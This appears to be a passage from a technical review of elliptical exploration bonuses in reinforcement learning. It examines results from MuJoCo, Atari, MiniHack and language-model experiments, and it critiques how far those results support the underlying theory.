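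In 2021, Ren and colleagues reported that SPEDE outperformed the leading methods of the time on several tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These results aren't evidence for a bonus, though they are sometimes cited as such, because SPEDE's theory concerns Thompson sampling. The baselines are also now dated.

### Switching the bonus on and off

Huang and colleagues tested a practical variant of Opt-AC on six continuous-control tasks, comparing SAC, SAC with learned features, and SAC with learned features and an elliptical bonus. The other studies lack this direct comparison. The table shows the final scores, averaged over four seeds; higher is better. The last column shows the difference between the two versions with learned features, with a standard error calculated from the published standard deviations.

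| Task | SAC | Features | Features and bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,081 | 2,701 | 1,910 | −791 ± 393 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,994 | 6,152 | 6,454 | +302 ± 406 |
| Hopper | 1,316 | 1,449 | 1,431 | −18 ± 402 |
| Reacher | −4.81 | −5.75 | −3.86 | +1.89 ± 0.43 |
| Pendulum | 156 | 153 | 153 | 0 ± 2.5 |
| InvertedPendulum | −0.0028 | −0.0028 | −0.0029 | about 0 |

The bonus clearly helped on Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. It probably hurt on Ant, where the score fell below that of plain SAC. On the other four tasks, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

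Huang and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that the bonus consistently improves performance on tasks with sparse or delayed rewards, "such as Ant and HalfCheetah". The bonus didn't improve performance on Ant, and the gain on HalfCheetah was smaller than its standard error. Both tasks also normally reward the robot at every step for moving forward, so neither is a good example of sparse reward. The results show that adding a bonus to an ordinary control task doesn't reliably help. They can't rule out that a bonus helps on tasks that require long-range exploration, because the experiments included no such task and used only four seeds.

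Besides using continuous actions, the tested algorithm differs from the analyzed one in how it computes policies. The analyzed algorithm builds each policy backward in a fixed model, while the tested one keeps improving a single policy by the SAC rule as its model and critic change. Huang and colleagues say that testing the analyzed algorithm would require new experiments.

The features come from a network trained to predict the next state, assuming Gaussian noise. Under that model, transition probabilities are linear in random Fourier features of the prediction, but not in the network's hidden layer φ. The implementation replaces the fixed Fourier features with a trainable two-layer network on top of φ. This may well make training easier, but the proof only covers a bonus computed from the features in which the transitions are linear.

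The bonus would be too large to use here at its theoretical size. Opt-AC multiplies a capped elliptical norm by 3H, so in an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus at its cap would be 3,000 times the largest possible reward for one step. Even with α = 1, the bonus would shrink to the size of that reward only after nine million samples in a direction.

### Thompson sampling on hard Atari games

Thompson sampling can use the same covariance matrix as a bonus. Nabati, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bellman Method*, estimate action values as φ(s, a)ᵀθ̂. Before each stretch of play, the agent draws

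θ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σΣ⁻¹,

then takes the actions that look best under the drawn θ. The estimated value of a pair therefore varies between draws with a standard deviation of √σ × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). This is exactly the elliptical bonus with α = √σ, except that the agent adds a random multiple of it instead of the full amount. A poorly sampled action looks better than its estimate in half of the draws and worse in the other half.

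Nabati and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with ten seeds and 100 million steps of play. They also reported results for nine games that an earlier study identified as difficult, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. The scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

The experiments paired two kinds of features with two kinds of exploration. The baseline, DQN, learns features only by fitting its current value function. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action that has the highest estimated value but occasionally takes a random one.

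| Features | Exploration | Mean, all games | Mean, hard games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | ε-greedy | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN | Thompson sampling | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| Spectral Bellman | ε-greedy | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| Spectral Bellman | Thompson sampling | 2.23 | 0.45 |

On the hard games, better features alone raised the score by 0.09 and Thompson sampling alone raised it by 0.06. Together they raised it by 0.21, which is 0.06 more than the sum of the separate gains. We would expect this if elliptical norms are more useful when the features are better, but the scores are uncertain enough that the extra gain could be chance. The method also improved R2D2, a stronger agent with a recurrent network. Its mean score on the hard games rose from 0.40 to 0.45 with the new features, and to 0.61 when Thompson sampling was added.

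These averages may depend on only a few games. With the new features on DQN, Thompson sampling raised the mean score on the hard games by 0.12 but the median by only 0.01. Over nine games, a mean gain of 0.12 adds up to about 1.1, which could come from one or two games. The set also includes *Pong*, where points come often and exploration is hardly the main difficulty.

Thompson sampling hurt performance in some games. Nabati and colleagues mention *Breakout*, where a single wrong move can lose a life, and suggest reducing the noise once the agent plays well enough. In theory, the noise in Thompson sampling should also shrink as Σ grows.

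This implementation keeps some parts of the theory. The values are linear in the features, and the agent limits the features to length 1. But the learned features still have no error bound. The experiments support using the elliptical norm to guide exploration. They don't test near-optimism, because the agent never adds a bonus to its reward and never plans in a learned model.

### Bonuses that start again in every episode

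Some algorithms that aren't designed to satisfy the theory also use the elliptical formula. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff et al., 2022) introduced E3B for environments that change between episodes, such as games with a new map each time. Its bonus is φ(s)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s), without the square root, and Σ is computed from only the states visited earlier in the same episode.

The features come from an inverse-dynamics model, a network that predicts which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. To make this prediction, the network doesn't need to represent things that the agent can't influence. If the features did include such things, a flickering screen on a wall could keep producing new features and attract the agent indefinitely.

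Suppose a building has ten rooms, each with its own one-hot feature vector, and λ = 1. The first visit to a room in an episode earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. An agent that visits every room once earns a total of 10, while one that stays in the first room for ten steps earns about 2.9. Because the matrix is reset every episode, these totals are the same after a million episodes. If it were never reset, the bonus for a room visited once per episode would by then be about one millionth.

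The reset makes sense if the next episode takes place in a different building, because the agent has not yet explored the new one. Henaff and colleagues reported the best results so far on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. E3B also matched existing methods in the 3D game environment VizDoom. In Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces, it explored more than existing methods when the agents received no reward.

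Little of the guarantee remains. The elliptical potential lemma holds within an episode if the features stay fixed, so it limits the total bonus the agent can earn there. But the total over all episodes can grow in proportion to their number, so the lemma no longer gives a regret bound. The bonus also doesn't cover a model's error, since E3B has no transition model. And because the bonus never fades, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus may always differ from the one that maximizes reward. In the ten-room building, an agent sent to deliver a parcel to the second room would still earn a bonus for visiting the other eight.

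E3B provides good evidence that elliptical norms of learned features help an agent find new situations. Its bonus is designed to leave out what the agent did in earlier episodes, so the results are no evidence that these norms measure how much the agent has left to learn.

### Features from a language model

A language model provides features without extra training. As it processes a text, it computes vectors called hidden states, which tend to be similar for texts with similar content. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls et al., 2025) uses these vectors to compute elliptical bonuses for the model's own answers. The question is treated as the state and the whole answer as the action.

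One application needs no reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a question, and the method selects a small, varied subset for a verifier to check. Suppose there are eight answers. Six use one approach and have features (1, 0), and two use another and have features (0, 1). If only the second approach is correct, two answers picked at random include a correct one 46% of the time. Elliptical selection always includes a correct one, because choosing the first answer lowers the norm in that answer's direction, so the second choice is an answer of the other kind. FLAMBE's elliptical planner chooses policies in much the same way.

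For the model Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, Tuyls and colleagues found that this made verification more than 50% more efficient on almost all tasks. They also added the bonus to the reward when training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the resulting model was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, was within 256. The GRPO model was trained without the bonus, so the comparison is direct evidence on whether exploration helps.

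This setting avoids several of the difficulties in the theory. If the hidden states come from a frozen model, the feature map never changes and the elliptical potential lemma applies. The agent takes only one action per question, so it doesn't have to plan and model error can't build up over later steps. The problem is then essentially a linear bandit, where a bonus bounds the error if the expected reward is linear in the features.

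The bonus has no guarantee unless an answer's correctness is linear in the language model's hidden states, which it may not be. Two answers can have nearly identical hidden states even though only one contains a fatal arithmetic mistake. Checking one would then lower the bonus for the other. Hidden states can also differ for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as style or language, and an unusual answer may be nonsense. The method therefore depends on a verifier that can reject bad answers with little effort, which is available for competition mathematics but not for most things people ask a language model to do.
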